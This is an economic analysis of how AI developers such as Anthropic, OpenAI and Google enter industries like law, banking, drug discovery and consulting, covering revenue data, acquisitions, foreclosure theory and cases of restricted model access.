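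AI could help drug developers far more by choosing better drugs than by writing reports faster. If agents eliminated ten weeks of report writing, they would shorten an average programme by less than 2 percent. They can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Suppose each drug that enters trials costs $100 million on average. With a success rate of 8 percent, a company spends $1.25 billion for every drug it gets approved. Doubling the success rate by choosing better drugs would save $625 million per approved drug, even if trials became no cheaper or faster.

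Drug discovery also suits licensing unusually well. Teece notes that patents give considerable protection to new chemical products, and companies can hire contractors to run trials and make drugs. A developer that discovered a promising molecule could patent it and sell it to a drug company, or pay for the trials and keep more of the profit. If it paid for the trials, it would have to wait about a decade for its money, with a high chance of getting nothing.

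A developer's lead in biology may not last long enough to matter. Azoulay and colleagues point out that structural biology relies mostly on public data and has technically sophisticated users. Academic researchers released their own protein model, RoseTTAFold, soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

Medical software is usually quicker to bring to market than a drug. If a tool is similar enough to one already on sale, the FDA aims to decide on it within 90 days of review time. The developer would then face a problem closer to EMI's, since hospitals need the tool to work with their records and need somebody to train staff and fix faults. It could hire people for this work or leave it to companies that already supply hospitals. Treating patients directly would be harder, because doctors need licences and many US states restrict companies from employing them to practise medicine.

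### Banking

Market data is probably the easiest of a bank's assets for a developer to get. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) reports that LSEG, Daloopa and PitchBook supply their financial data to both AI developers and specialised startups. These suppliers earn money whichever AI product the banks choose. A developer that rents such data can match its competitors but gains no advantage over them.

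Capital is harder for an entrant to provide, because a bank needs enough of it to absorb losses. US regulators consider a bank well capitalised only if, among other things, its total capital is at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Ordinary business loans generally count in full, so a bank that lends $10 billion to businesses needs about $1 billion of capital to meet that standard. The owners don't spend that money, but if they want a 10 percent return on it, the bank has to earn them $100 million a year. A better model might reduce losses and the cost of processing each loan, but the bank still couldn't use the same dollar of capital in two places at once.

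A decision on a bank licence needn't take long. The US agency that charters national banks aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application, although preparing the application and raising the capital can take much longer.

The larger obstacle for a developer that wants to be in many industries is that owning an ordinary US bank limits what else it can do. The Bank Holding Company Act generally restricts a company that controls a bank to banking and other financial activities. A developer that owned a bank couldn't normally own a drug company too, and it might not even be able to keep selling its model to the general public. Some exceptions exist, such as industrial banks, which some commercial companies can own. But for ordinary banks, US law rules out most of the economies of scope that a general model might create.

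A developer can work with a bank instead of owning one. The bank makes the loans and holds the capital, while the developer finds customers or assesses applications for a fee. This is much cheaper, but it leaves a large part of the profit with the bank. A developer trading with its own money would need capital and market access, but usually not a bank charter.

### Can agents lower these barriers?

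Much of k is office work that AI agents could do. They can write the software that connects a product to a customer's records, draft applications to regulators, and generate practice cases where real data is private. If a share s of k consists of such work, and agents make it cheaper by a fraction r, then the remaining cost is

k(1 − sr)

If k is $1 billion and r is 0.9, entering an industry would cost $0.28 billion before adaptation costs when office work is 80 percent of k, and $0.82 billion when it is 20 percent. In the ten-industry example, SC would rise from 4.3 to 6.5 with the 80 percent share, but only to 4.7 with the 20 percent share.

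Application companies can use the same agents, so their costs would fall too, but existing firms would lose part of their head start. In an earlier example, a company that rented the model and already owned $0.3 billion of the necessary assets could enter for $1 billion, while the developer would need $1.1 billion. If agents made all those assets 80 percent cheaper to reproduce, entry would cost the company $0.44 billion and the developer $0.3 billion. As before, though, the developer's advantage comes only from the API margin, which it would lose by replacing its customer.

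The clearest recent evidence that agents reduce entry costs comes from law, and it mostly concerns small companies. Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, reports that Alecto, a law firm built around AI, wants to be the UK's leading provider of property legal services in 2027. Hilborne (2026), in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*, describes another firm that uses agents for most of the preparation for legal work and plans to apply for an English licence. If firms like these can enter with tens of millions of pounds or less, k is much lower for routine legal work than the hypothetical $1 billion. But it is lower for everyone, including people who have never trained a general model.

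Agents have also made some progress with data and business software, but Harvey needed data from human experts to train Tenet, and GPT-6 Astra still scores under 50 percent on AutomationBench's business workflows. A partly correct integration can be useful while someone fixes it, whereas an application to a regulator may lose its place in the queue if it is only partly correct.

Queues could become a bigger problem as applications get cheaper to write. Arizona's ABS programme had a backlog in 2024, and its committee needed extra staff help and an outside investigation firm to deal with it. If agents doubled applications and the committee's capacity stayed the same, the average applicant would wait longer. Regulators could reduce delays by using AI themselves or changing their procedures. In 2025 the FDA announced a programme to review certain priority drugs in one or two months. For an average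 drug, cutting the review from ten months to two would shorten the whole process by about 6 percent.

Cheaper legal work also hasn't made US states much more willing to let nonlawyers own law firms, partly because of distrust of the owners. An Arizona Republic investigation found that 10 percent of licensees had been accused of mishandling cases, misleading clients or defrauding consumers. An earlier Stanford report had found official disciplinary proceedings against only two firms and little evidence of harm. Better agents could reduce mistakes, but states would still have to decide whether investors should profit from legal advice.

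### Where the model is most of the cost

The model tends to be the main cost when the work is digital, customers can check it themselves, and nobody needs a licence to do it. Software development, translation, routine research and much customer support fit this description. So do many tools for lawyers, doctors and bankers, as long as the professionals remain responsible for the result. In these fields agents can also do much of the remaining setup, so k is likely to keep falling.

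The model is a small part of the cost where a business has to put up capital, test products on people, or own factories or hospitals. Banks, insurers and drug makers are the clearest cases. The same is true of elite law firms, since much of what their clients pay for is reputation. For routine legal work, the model could be a small or large part of the cost depending on location, because an AI company can apply for a licence to serve clients directly in England but can only sell to lawyers in most US states.

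Low barriers may not help the developer's profits, since anyone who can rent a comparable model can enter too. A developer would do best where its model is clearly better or where it already has something scarce, such as direct access to many potential customers for the new product.

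## Which industries AI developers have entered so far

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were selling AI tools for law, finance, medicine, design and many other kinds of work. Most of these tools help the companies that already do the work. In a few industries, such as taxis and consulting, a developer or its parent company has started its own business.

### The record to December 2026

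All three companies rent their models to customers in nearly every field. The table lists their main steps beyond that, with launch or announcement dates. "Product" means a tool the developer sells for one kind of work. "Business" means the developer or its parent does the industry's work itself, alone or with partners.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and its parent, Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
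| Coding | Product: Claude Code, February 2025 | Product: Codex, April 2025 | Product: Antigravity, November 2025 |
| Security | Product: Claude Security, 2026 | Product: Aardvark, October 2025 | Product: cloud security software from Wiz, which Google agreed to buy in March 2025 |
| Law | Product: a legal plug-in, early 2026; Claude for Legal, May 2026 | Mainly rental, to companies such as Harvey | Mainly rental |
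| Finance | Product: Claude for Financial Services, July 2025; finance agents, May 2026 | Product: tools for bankers' office work, 2026 | Mainly rental |
| Health | Product: Claude for Healthcare, January 2026 | Product: ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Mainly rental, including medical models, from 2023 |
| Drug discovery | Product: Claude for Life Sciences, October 2025. Business: plan to develop drugs, mid-2026 | Rental and joint research, including a protein model with Retro Biosciences, 2025 | Business: Isomorphic Labs, 2021 |
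| Design | Product: Claude Design, 2026 | Product: image tools in ChatGPT, March 2025 | Product: Stitch, May 2025 |
| Consulting | Business: Ode, 2026; a European firm planned | Business: OpenAI Deployment Company, May 2026 | Mainly rental, through partners |
| Consumer services | Product: Claude apps, 2023 | Product: ChatGPT, November 2022 | Product: Gemini app, 2023. Business: Waymo's driverless taxis, open to the public from 2020 |

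None of the AI developers' entries into law, finance or health involves practising law, making loans or treating patients. This is roughly as expected, given the licences, capital and liability those businesses involve. Coding and design involve much less of all three.

Anthropic has launched industry products especially quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) cites a count of 13 industry-specific tools between February 2025 and May 2026, or about one every five weeks. Olson's *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* reports that the company had roughly 2,000 employees when it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. This pace fits the earlier estimate that adapting a general model costs little, but if so, the number of launches is a poor measure of success.

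The range of industries is also narrower than the product names suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, lists a single industry code, 7372 (packaged software). Economists who relied on such codes would count Anthropic as a single-industry firm. The code is fairly accurate here, because tools for lawyers and tools for bankers are both software, though Villalonga showed that company reports can be misleading about how many industries a firm operates in.

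Developers have already abandoned some ventures. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, in September 2025 and announced its closure in March 2026. Press reports linked the decision to scarce computing power and a new focus on coding and business customers. Generating video takes a lot of computing power per dollar of revenue, so a developer short of chips would have good reason to drop it early. In 2020 Google announced Plex, an account that Citigroup and other banks would provide through Google's payment app, but it abandoned the plan in October 2021, before launch.

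### How Anthropic's revenue divides

Accounts of Anthropic's filing, made public on October 26, 2026 and updated a week later, divide its revenue by how customers pay and how much they spend, but not by industry. Sacra gives these figures:

| Period | Source of revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2026 | Payment by usage | 79% |
| | Subscriptions | 21% |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | About 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each | 74% |
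| | About 40 million smaller customers | 26% |
| First nine months of 2026 | Five largest customers | About 25% |
| | Everyone else | About 75% |

Renting out the model probably brings in less than 79 percent of revenue, though how much less can't be worked out from the published figures. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes a similar figure for the first half of the year as revenue through the API. But Anthropic's business plans also charge for usage at API rates, on top of a fee for each user. A bank whose programmers use Claude Code may therefore count towards the 79 percent in the same way as an application company that builds on the model.

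Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year average about $2.2 million each, while smaller customers average about $230. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that a year earlier only about 950 customers had reached $100,000, and that about 250 now pay more than $10 million. The five largest customers' share of revenue has fallen. Sacra puts it at 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half.

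Most of the revenue seems to come from coding. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) reports that a Claude Code user at the 95th percentile of business users spends about 20 times as much per month as a business user who doesn't use Claude Code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't code spend an average of under $75 a month, so a heavy coding user may spend up to about $1,500.

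This makes expansion into other industries look less impressive so far. Anthropic would need about 11 million office users paying $75 a month to add $10 billion of revenue a year. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but if all of them spent $75 a month, Anthropic would receive only about $420 million a year. Its total revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

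Revenue from office work could still catch up with revenue from coding. Anthropic says in its filing that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, attracted users faster after its January 2026 launch than Claude Code had at the same stage. Cowork's users may also spend more as they delegate longer tasks. But user growth doesn't measure revenue, and Anthropic earns far less from a typical office worker than from a heavy coder.

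Coding creates further demand for Anthropic's rental business, which other fields may not do. Hobart points out that programmers use Claude to write software that itself sends requests to an AI model, such as a trip planner or a tool for sorting email. A customer pays once to have the program written, then keeps paying as the program uses the model. A lawyer who uses Claude to review a contract doesn't usually create new demand for the model. The added demand from coding raises revenue rather than lowering costs, so it isn't strictly an economy of scope.

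Estimates of market share also suggest that Anthropic is strongest in coding. PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code at 54 percent of enterprise coding, with annual recurring revenue of $2.5 billion. *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (Rieger, 2026) gives Anthropic 41 percent of the whole enterprise market. If coding made up half of that market, Anthropic's share of the rest would be only 28 percent. But the two estimates may use different definitions, and the 54 percent matches a figure that Menlo Ventures, one of Anthropic's investors, published in December 2025.

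The $2.5 billion figure is also old. Anthropic gave the same figure in February 2026, when its total annualized revenue was $14 billion, so Claude Code then accounted for about 18 percent of revenue. Coding as a whole made up a larger share, because the Claude Code figure excludes companies such as Cursor, which rent the model for their own coding tools and count as API customers.

Dina reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent. For every $1 million that customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $9 million, even counting those who left. That is extremely high, but it covers a period when coding agents were spreading very fast. We can't tell from it whether customers will stay once their use stops growing, or whether those in law or health behave like those in software.

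### When a supplier becomes a competitor

Anthropic says in its filing that the building blocks it offers customers "are the same ones we use to build our own applications". Rijo quotes this in describing the Claude Platform, which companies use to connect their own products to the model. If the claim holds in practice, an application company can build anything Anthropic can, though it still pays the API margin.

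Application companies seem more worried than Anthropic's description suggests. PYMNTS, citing *The Information*, reports that Anthropic no longer always warns customers before launching products that might compete with theirs. Rieger reports that the launch of Claude Design surprised the design-software company Figma, which had worked with Anthropic on AI tools. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic quiere el negocio de sus clientes* ("Anthropic wants its customers' business"), says that in design, health care and legal services, Anthropic will compete with companies that use its technology.

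Drug discovery could become the most serious case. When Anthropic announced in mid-2026 that it would soon develop drugs itself, it also promoted its work with Sanofi and Novo Nordisk, two drug companies that use its models. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, suggested that businesses might be giving Anthropic their data on top of the fees they pay. The investors David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya made similar criticisms. Rieger notes that all three have interests in Anthropic's competitors, and their warnings aren't evidence that Anthropic has misused anyone's data. But even without such evidence, a drug company could decide that it prefers a supplier that doesn't develop drugs.

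An AI developer that competes with its customers can lose them. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. If a legal software company pays Anthropic $10 million a year and $4 million of that is profit, losing the company costs Anthropic $4 million a year. Anthropic would gain overall only if its own legal product made more than $4 million a year in profit from customers it won from that company.

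One customer's departure is negligible beside revenue of $17 billion a quarter, so it probably won't deter Anthropic from selling legal tools. Losing one of its five largest customers would matter much more, since they spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026.

Other application companies still pay to use Anthropic's models but try to offer something Anthropic doesn't. PYMNTS describes companies that emphasise how well their products fit an industry's workflows, that meet its requirements for monitoring AI, or that offer a choice of models. The choice of models is probably the hardest for a developer to match. Industry knowledge and monitoring tools are easier to copy, though copying them adds to the cost of entering each industry.

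### What procurement data can measure

Companies' purchasing data could in principle show whether AI tools are replacing older software. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that AI providers made up 8 percent of spending in data from Zip, which sells purchase-management software. That is a substantial share for such a new kind of supplier, but it provides little evidence about whether developers are displacing specialists.

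The 8 percent includes both developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and application companies such as Cursor and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. If a customer switched from Cursor to Claude Code, the total wouldn't change. Application companies also pass some of their customers' money on to developers as API fees, which Zip can't see in its customers' purchases.

AI's share of software spending can also rise without any cut to spending on other software. A company that keeps spending $100 million on ordinary software and adds $8.7 million for AI will devote 8 percent of the total to AI. To find out whether AI products displace other software, we would need to follow the same companies over time and see which contracts they ended or reduced after buying an AI product.

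The sample may be unusual too. Zip's customers are companies that buy enough to need purchasing software. Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, publishes estimates of how many of its customers pay for each developer's products. Its customers include many young technology companies, which tend to adopt AI early. Ramp's measure also counts a company with one subscription the same as one with thousands, and it can miss models that customers buy through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Data like this is more useful for tracking changes among one payment firm's customers than for estimating a developer's share of an industry.

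### Share prices after product launches

In early February 2026, shares in software and financial services companies lost about $300 billion in a week, apparently because of Anthropic's new legal product. Olson, who reported the fall, concedes that blaming a market rout on a single trigger may seem pointless to some readers. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, fell about 16 percent in one day, and RELX, which owns the competing legal database LexisNexis, fell about 14 percent. Later that month, CrowdStrike and other cybersecurity companies fell after Anthropic introduced a tool that finds flaws in code. IBM lost about 13 percent after Anthropic described how Claude Code could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use.

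These falls show that investors had become more pessimistic, but they don't show that any customer had cancelled a contract. A share price depends on profits many years ahead. If a company earns D next year, its profits grow at a rate g forever, and investors want a return of r, its value is

V = D / (r − g)

With profits of $100 million, growth of 3 percent and a required return of 8 percent, the company is worth $2 billion. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 2 percent, its value falls by 17 percent to about $1.67 billion, even though next year's profits are the same. Thomson Reuters's value fell by about the same percentage.

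A forecast of lower profits could be correct even if Anthropic does not take over the industry. Thomson Reuters could lose sales to an application company like Harvey, or a law firm could build its own tools on a rented model. Competition could also force Thomson Reuters to cut its prices, even if it kept all its customers. Any of these would justify a lower share price, and in some, most of the benefit would go to lawyers and their clients.

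Hobart notes that by November many shares connected with AI had also fallen, not only those of companies that AI might replace. He attributes this to heavy spending at companies such as Google, doubts about how much of that spending smaller cloud companies would receive, and the difficulty of predicting how AI will affect businesses such as Reddit. A fall in a company's share price therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is displacing the company.

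Company results are better evidence, but the earliest ones came too soon to show much. Two days after its shares fell, Thomson Reuters reported that revenue had grown by about 7 percent in 2025, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, but those sales came before the legal product existed. By October, Anthropic's non-coding business users were still spending less than $75 a month on average. That seems too little to suggest that AI is rapidly replacing professional software, though a cheap tool could still hurt competitors somewhat by forcing them to lower their prices.

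The investors who sold could still be right. In the example above, next year's profits make up less than 5 percent of the company's value, so one good year would be weak evidence about whether the original price was too high. Lower renewal rates, smaller contracts and falling prices over several years would be much stronger evidence of displacement. Whether customers switched to a developer's product or to another company's would also matter.

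### How much entry depends on the shared model

Most of the developers' industry products are a thin layer around a general model. Claude for Legal, for example, is a plug-in that gives the model instructions and connects it to other software. Sacra describes the same two components across Anthropic's products. "Skills" are written procedures for particular tasks, and the Model Context Protocol connects Claude to outside tools and data. An accountant and a lawyer can therefore use the same model with different instructions and files.

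Even Anthropic's most specialised products follow this pattern. Mythos 5.1, which it offers to selected customers in cybersecurity and life sciences, uses the same model as the widely available Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards. Anthropic therefore spreads the cost of training that model across fields, as the ten-industry example assumes.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar 2026) finds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This suggests that customers mainly pay for the quality of the latest model, not for a legal or financial product that keeps its value for years. Part of that share may instead reflect Anthropic moving its own products to each new model, without customers choosing the model themselves. Either way, a developer has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales.

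An improvement to a general model can help all of its developer's industry products at once. Anthropic says a task costs about 40 percent less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A specialist that trained its own models would have to find such an improvement itself, but one that rents Opus 5.5 gets the same reduction. If customers pay 40 percent less per task, Anthropic's revenue falls unless they run about 67 percent more tasks.

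A developer whose products all use one model could also lose customers in law, finance and coding at the same time if that model has weaknesses. A conglomerate that makes jet engines and sells insurance is unlikely to have the same problem in both businesses in the same quarter. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to several versions of Claude Opus that users disliked, to concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models, and to a strong rival model from OpenAI. Because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, the published figures don't show whether growth in its other products slowed as much.

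Developers may also find it easier to sell one general product than many industry products. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chat application, so users could move from a question to a longer task in the same conversation. A lawyer and a marketing manager would use the same application, each with their own files and instructions. If the general application is good enough, the developer gains economies of scope without running separate businesses. Industry products would then mostly be a way to explain to each kind of customer what the general product can do.

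A good model doesn't by itself guarantee many customers, even in the consumer market, where a developer needs no licence and little adaptation. According to Sacra, ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and the Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Anthropic's models have been among the best throughout this period, yet it has concentrated on businesses and has far fewer users. OpenAI had an early lead, and Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Chrome and Android phones.

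### Waymo and Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has gone further into other industries than Anthropic or OpenAI, but not by copying a general model. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, before general models like Gemini existed. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It relied on detailed maps, software trained for driving, and cars fitted with cameras, radar and laser sensors.

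Waymo has attracted passengers, with about 14 million trips in 2025, but it has needed a great deal of money, raising $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. Alphabet reports Waymo's results with those of its other experimental businesses, and together they had revenue of about $1.6 billion and an operating loss of about $4.4 billion in 2024. Claude Code, by contrast, reached annual revenue of $2.5 billion about a year after its launch as a preview.

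The difference is partly due to timing. Claude Code could use a model that Anthropic had already trained, while Waymo started before such models existed. General models have since become more relevant to driving. In 2024, for example, Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model on Gemini. A company that started today might therefore reach a working system sooner, but it would still have to buy or equip cars, test them in each city, get permits, and pay for accidents.

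Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021 to discover drugs, is closer to the businesses that developers are now considering. It grew out of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is useful across much of biology but not in law, banking or programming, so Isomorphic's entry into drug discovery didn't depend on a general-purpose model.

Isomorphic has so far earned money mainly from its partners. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million upfront, with up to about $2.9 billion more if the research met certain goals. In 2025 it raised $600 million, partly from investors outside Alphabet. Its leaders hoped to begin human trials by the end of that year, but later moved the target to the end of 2026. These are reasonable results for a young drug company, but it may take another decade to learn whether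 its drugs work.

Waymo and Isomorphic drew on Alphabet's money, researchers, computing power and well-known name, but large companies have always shared such resources between their businesses. Alphabet's experience is therefore evidence that a rich technology company can enter distant industries if it is willing to wait and spend. It is much weaker evidence that a general model makes such entry cheap.

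Anthropic's drug programme could be a better test than Isomorphic, because it starts from a general model. The company has an internal life-sciences laboratory and a trial version of a product that connects its models to scientific databases and analysis tools. Sacra finds no separately reported or commercially significant revenue from scientific research so far. If Anthropic can bring several drugs to trials with far fewer people than a typical drug company, that would suggest an economy of scope that Isomorphic's history can't demonstrate, though a drug company that pays to use Claude might need equally few people.

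### Acquisitions and joint ventures

AI developers have bought companies and shared ownership with partners to enter industries, which suggests that copying the model is not enough. Google agreed to pay $32 billion for the cloud-security company Wiz, although Google already had security products and a leading AI model. Wiz brought customers, specialist staff and software that many large companies already trusted. The price was 32 times the $1 billion per industry that complementary assets cost in the ten-industry example.

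AI developers have sought outside technology and staff even in coding, the field where their models are strongest. OpenAI tried to acquire Windsurf, a coding-software company, for about $3 billion in 2025. When that deal collapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its engineers. Anthropic later bought Bun, which makes software that Claude Code runs on. A developer with unlimited copies of a good engineer might have built these products itself. The deals suggest that these companies then valued saving time and hiring experienced people more than the money an acquisition would cost.

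Acquisitions are ambiguous evidence, because companies also buy others to keep them away from rivals or because their own shares are highly valued and easy to use as payment. The consulting ventures are better evidence because it is clearer what the partners contribute. Anthropic set up Ode with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and the partners planned to invest $1.5 billion. OpenAI started the OpenAI Deployment Company with four other private equity firms in May 2026. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a third venture, which would open offices in London and Berlin by the end of the year.

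Each of these ventures puts people inside customers' businesses to help them use AI. The planned European firm would employ engineers and consultants, even though Anthropic's partner, Hg, already has about 150 AI specialists working with the companies it owns. Those companies are also likely customers. So a private equity firm contributes capital, access to many businesses at once, and the authority to encourage them to change how they work, none of which a developer can produce by running more copies of its model.

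The need for so many consultants suggests that adaptation costs more than further training alone. It also suggests a kind of economy of scope that depends on people, because engineers who have introduced Claude at one insurer can probably do it faster at the next. Their experience may help less at a hospital, as Wernerfelt's theory would predict.

Consulting also makes the developers compete with some of their own distributors. Stanciuc names Deloitte and PwC among the companies the new ventures will compete with, but PwC is building Claude into its work for clients, and Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to train and support partners like these. Established consultants have far more staff and existing relationships than Ode, so Anthropic would probably lose more by driving them away than it could earn by replacing them. But they can also sell OpenAI's or Google's models, which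 gives Anthropic a reason to want some consultants of its own.

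## How entry could concentrate markets

Anthropic rents its models to coding, design and legal software companies while competing with them, and OpenAI and Google also compete with some of their customers. This could concentrate markets in three ways, each of which could happen without the others. A few developers could supply nearly all the models, a few companies could dominate one industry, or the same few companies could lead many industries.

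The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Three hypothetical economies have very different scores:

| Situation | HHI for models | HHI in each industry | Same leaders everywhere? |
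|---|---|---|---|
| One developer supplies 20 equal application companies in each industry | 10,000 | 500 | No |
| Ten equal developers supply models, and a different pair of companies splits each industry | 1,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Ten equal developers supply models, and the same three of them each have 20% of every industry, with tiny firms sharing the rest | 1,000 | About 1,200 | Yes |

In the first economy, a law firm could choose between 20 products, but they would all depend on the same supplier. The concentration in the second economy can arise without AI, and Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk have long dominated insulin in this way. Unusual economies of scope might produce the third, where no single market would count as highly concentrated. The three developers would still have competitors in every market, so this economy is far from the single giant firm discussed earlier.

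Concentration in the supply of AI models could lead to concentration in the industries that use them. A dominant model developer might use its position to weaken the application companies it competes with, first in one industry and then in others.

### When a supplier gains by weakening its customers

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies an input to its competitors or gives them a worse version. Foreclosure often doesn't raise the supplier's profit. In the earlier single-monopoly-profit example, a developer without close rivals made 20.25 by renting its model to many competing application companies, and would have made the same by replacing them. Joseph Farrell and Philip Weiser reviewed the exceptions to this result in 2003, and at least three could apply to AI.

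The developer may be unable to charge the full monopoly price for its model. Suppose a regulator caps the price at 2 in the same example, where demand is P = 10 − Q and each unit costs 1 to produce. Competing application companies would then sell 8 units at a price of 2, and the developer would make a profit of 8. If it stopped renting out the model and sold the product itself, it would make a profit of 20.25, and customers would pay 5.5. A price cap without a duty to supply could therefore leave customers worse off. But if competition from other developers holds the price at 2, the developer would gain little by refusing to supply application companies, because they can rent another model.

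An application company may also become a competitor in models. Harvey and Cursor already train their own. If a customer has a 10 percent chance of becoming a rival and costing the developer $200 million a year, the developer might give up as much as $20 million a year in API profit to prevent it.

Finally, some products are useful even without the developer's model. A law firm that doesn't use AI may still pay for a database of court decisions. A developer that took over the market for such databases would gain profits it couldn't have collected by charging for its model.

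### Worse service instead of a higher price

A developer can weaken a competitor that relies on its model by giving it worse service, without cutting it off or charging it more. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that rents its model to several application companies and also sells a competing product. The developer first sets the API price and the quality of service, which includes response times, usage limits, access to new features and the length of documents the model can read. The application companies then decide whether to enter. Those that enter choose how much work to put into their products and what to charge, and customers choose among all the products.

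Besanson defines a product's quality as αq + (1 − α)e, where q is the quality of the developer's service, e is the company's own work, and α is the weight on the service. In equilibrium, the developer's own product gets better service than its competitors' products by

(1/γ) × {αm·s₀[(1 − s₀) + s] − pρη/q}

where m is the developer's profit margin on its own product, s₀ is that product's market share and s is the share of each competitor. The API price is p, ρ is the chance that a competitor enters, η measures how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is now the service that competitors get. A higher γ means that good service is more expensive to provide.

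The first term in the braces is the developer's gain from winning customers, and the second is the API revenue it loses when application companies stay away. The developer therefore discriminates more when its own product is very profitable and when customers care a lot about the quality of the service. It discriminates less when it earns a lot from the API or when application companies leave easily.

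For example, suppose a developer makes $4 a year on each user of a competitor's product and $20 on each user of its own. If the developer gives the competitor slower service and 100 of the competitor's 1,000 users leave, the developer loses $400 a year. If 30 of them switch to the developer's product, it gains $600 and ends up $200 ahead. If only 15 switch, it gains $300 and ends up $100 worse off.

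This assumes that the competitor can't rent a model from anyone else. If the competitor switches to another developer because of the slower service, the first developer loses $4,000 a year instead of gaining $200. Slower service is therefore unprofitable if the chance of a switch is more than about 5 percent.

Besanson's formal model has only one developer, although he counts three major suppliers of models to businesses. He justifies the simplification by arguing that a product built around one model's features is hard to move to another, but he accepts that the theory applies less well where companies use software that switches easily between models. This seems a serious limitation in 2026, when many application companies can use at least two good models.

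Besanson's estimates for particular companies deserve little weight. He describes them as illustrative, and the service gap of 0.27 he gives Google doesn't follow from his formula, which yields at most about 0.08 with the values he lists.

His qualitative comparison is more useful. He rates Anthropic's consumer products as a low risk because about 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses and the API, and giving those customers worse service would endanger that revenue. He sees a greater risk in coding, where Claude Code competes with products that pay to use Claude. But as of April 2026, he had found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service.

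Besanson also considers a developer that offers good service until customers have built their products around its model, then makes the service worse. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, programmers complained that Opus 4.6 had deteriorated, and some suspected the company of moving computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of chips or a change in what users asked for could have looked the same to outsiders.

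An audit could help separate these explanations. Testers would send identical requests through the developer's product and its API, at the same times of day, for several months. But a developer's product often includes its own instructions, search tools and stored results, so the testers would have to decide which differences are legitimate product features.

### Competition between application companies

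Even without foreclosure, the developer's profits depend on how its customers compete with each other. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies one developer and two competing companies that pay it to train its model further on their data. If the two companies have to compete harder on price, each earns less from improving its product and so buys less training, which leaves users with lower prices but worse products.

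Qian and colleagues find that policies promoting price competition help users only when computing power or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing power help only when those costs are low. As computing gets cheaper, policies promoting price competition may therefore stop helping users, and subsidies may start to help them.

In this analysis, policies that promote competition on quality, such as rules against exaggerating what an AI product can do, always help users. They also raise the developer's profit and lower the application companies' profits. For example, making the market for legal software more competitive could increase the profit of the company that supplies its AI models.

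### Access that developers cut or restricted

The best-known dispute concerns Windsurf, the coding company that OpenAI tried to buy in 2025. That June, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that reports of the takeover were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing power.

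Windsurf's users could still use one of the new Claude 4 models if they paid Anthropic for access themselves. American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Those three products also competed with Claude Code. This supports Kaplan's explanation, because if Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had reason to cut off Cursor as well.

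Later restrictions have mostly concerned security. *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, 卜's Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. At first the model gave worse answers to some questions about AI development, and Anthropic did not tell users. Researchers called this anticompetitive. Anthropic apologised and disclosed the limits but kept refusing the requests it had flagged, saying it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using the model in ways that created serious security risks.

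Anthropic also began to keep Fable users' data for 30 days, though it had previously let some customers opt out of any storage. The company cited trust and security, and said its staff couldn't read the stored conversations and it wouldn't train models on them. A law firm or hospital that can't accept those terms loses access to the model, much as it might if Anthropic raised the price.

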